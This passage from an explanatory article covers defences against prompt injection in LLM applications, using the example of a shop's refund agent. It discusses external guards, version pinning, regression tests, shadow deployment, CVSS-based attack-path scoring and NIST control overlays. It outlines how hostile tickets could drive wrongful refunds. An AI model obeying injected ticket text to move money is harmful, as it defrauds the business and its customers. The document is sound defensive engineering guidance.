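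Evtimov and colleagues recommend leaving the model unchanged and surrounding it with separate guards, which engineers can update as soon as they learn of a new attack. This is a good emergency measure, but how well it works depends on the guard. A fixed rule such as "no automatic refunds above 20 euros this week" is easy to test and hard to bypass. A learned guard that looks for suspicious inputs may have the same weaknesses as the model it protects. False alarms also add up across guards. If five guards each wrongly stop 1% of honest requests, independently of one another, together they stop 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%.

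A company that rents a model can often pin its version, so that the program always requests one exact release. Pinning prevents the provider from changing the shop's refund decisions overnight, but it also shuts out improvements, and newer LLMs have often resisted prompt injection better than older ones. Pinned libraries have the same drawback, because known flaws stay in place until someone upgrades. The team therefore needs a deadline for testing the pinned version's successor.

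Regression tests repeat earlier cases on every new version. The shop would test ordinary complaints and every attack it has seen, and check whether a wrongful payment reached the payment company, whatever the LLM wrote. An LLM's output varies, so each test has to run many times. These tests can detect the return of an old weakness but not an attack that nobody has tried.

The procedure that Sha and colleagues designed for factories also suits models. The new component first receives live data while the program records its outputs without using them. Once the outputs have settled, the program switches over. If it is replacing several components together and one switch fails, it can return to the old ones automatically. A new LLM could run beside the shop's old one in this way, as long as the program lets it look up orders but only records the refunds it requests. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang count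 having no way to return to an earlier version as a vulnerability in itself. Returning also brings back the old version's flaws, so the team may need a temporary guard.

### Finding the weak points before release

The quickest of three methods for examining a design is to treat the model as a threat actor and remove any access a hostile user should not have. This method needs no numbers, but it does not show which problems to fix first. nccdavid advises giving security testers the architecture documents, the model's instructions and the expected data formats, because testing an AI application from the outside is slow and its answers vary.

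*Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) rates risks across a whole production pipeline. It lists 15 assets, from the data store to the program that monitors the model's performance, and describes attackers by what they can access and what they know. Security experts rank the attributes of attacks, and the method converts the rankings into severity scores. The paper also extends MulVAL, a tool that works out how an attacker could move from one machine to the next. Without the extension, such tools treat training data like any other file, although changing it can affect decisions far beyond the computer that stores it. The method suits companies that train their own models, since a company that rents an LLM has few of the 15 assets.

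Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, follow complete attack paths through a modelled healthcare assistant. An attacker first needs a way in, such as a stolen login, and then has to carry out the attack. Each step receives an exploitability score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard scale for software flaws:

*E* = 8.22 × *AV* × *AC* × *PR* × *UI*.

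The four factors are how close the attacker must be, how complicated the attack is, what privileges it requires and whether a user has to take part. A higher score means an easier attack. The method uses the highest score when the attacker has a choice, and the lower score when two steps must follow each other.

| Defences against prompt injection | Getting in | Carrying out the attack | Whole path |
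|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Guardrails on prompts | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| Protection for every way in | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 |
| Both, plus human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 |

By these scores, protecting logins, devices and connections achieves more than guardrails do, and adding guardrails and human approval to those protections achieves nothing more. The scores are modelled, no one has compared them with real attacks, and the rules behind them are questionable. Two independent barriers that each let through 20% of attacks would together let through 4%, but the lower-score rule cannot rate the pair better than one barrier alone. Nagaraja and Bahsi consider this useful because it discourages spending twice on the same path.

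Another rule, which sets the complexity of the attack step by a majority of the possible ways in, is harder to defend because an attacker needs only the easiest one. Four of the five ways in are initially rated simple. Making two of those four complicated would lower the path's score from 3.89 to 2.22, even if the easiest way in remained just as easy.

The ranking also would not apply to the shop, where anyone may submit a ticket. No login protects that step, so its score stays at 3.89 and only defences at the later step can lower the path's score. The diagrams are probably more useful than the numbers. Most of the paths in the study received about the same overall severity, 7.5 out of 10, but tracing them showed that many ran through a few shared points, such as session handling and the code that coordinates the tools. The shop could start by treating its LLM as a threat actor and then draw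 paths only for actions that move money or disclose personal data.

### What official guidance asks for

NIST is adapting SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, to AI systems. NIST holds that organisations can use the catalogue to manage AI risks in ways similar to those they use for other software. Each adaptation, called an overlay, selects controls from the catalogue and adjusts them for one kind of use. NIST proposes overlays for generative assistants, predictive models, single agents and groups of agents. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), a draft outline from January, schedules the overlay for predictive models before the one for generative AI and adds another for AI developers. That month, the only related publication listed on the project's page was a taxonomy of attacks and defences from March 2025.

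The catalogue already contains controls for least privilege, separation of duties, process isolation and failing into a known state. These match the methods described here, but each organisation must decide where in its design to enforce them. The NCSC's David C gives more specific advice, which is to reduce an LLM's privileges to those of whoever wrote its input. Under this advice, an LLM in the shop that has read a ticket could propose a refund to the certified procedure, but it would have no account with the payment company.
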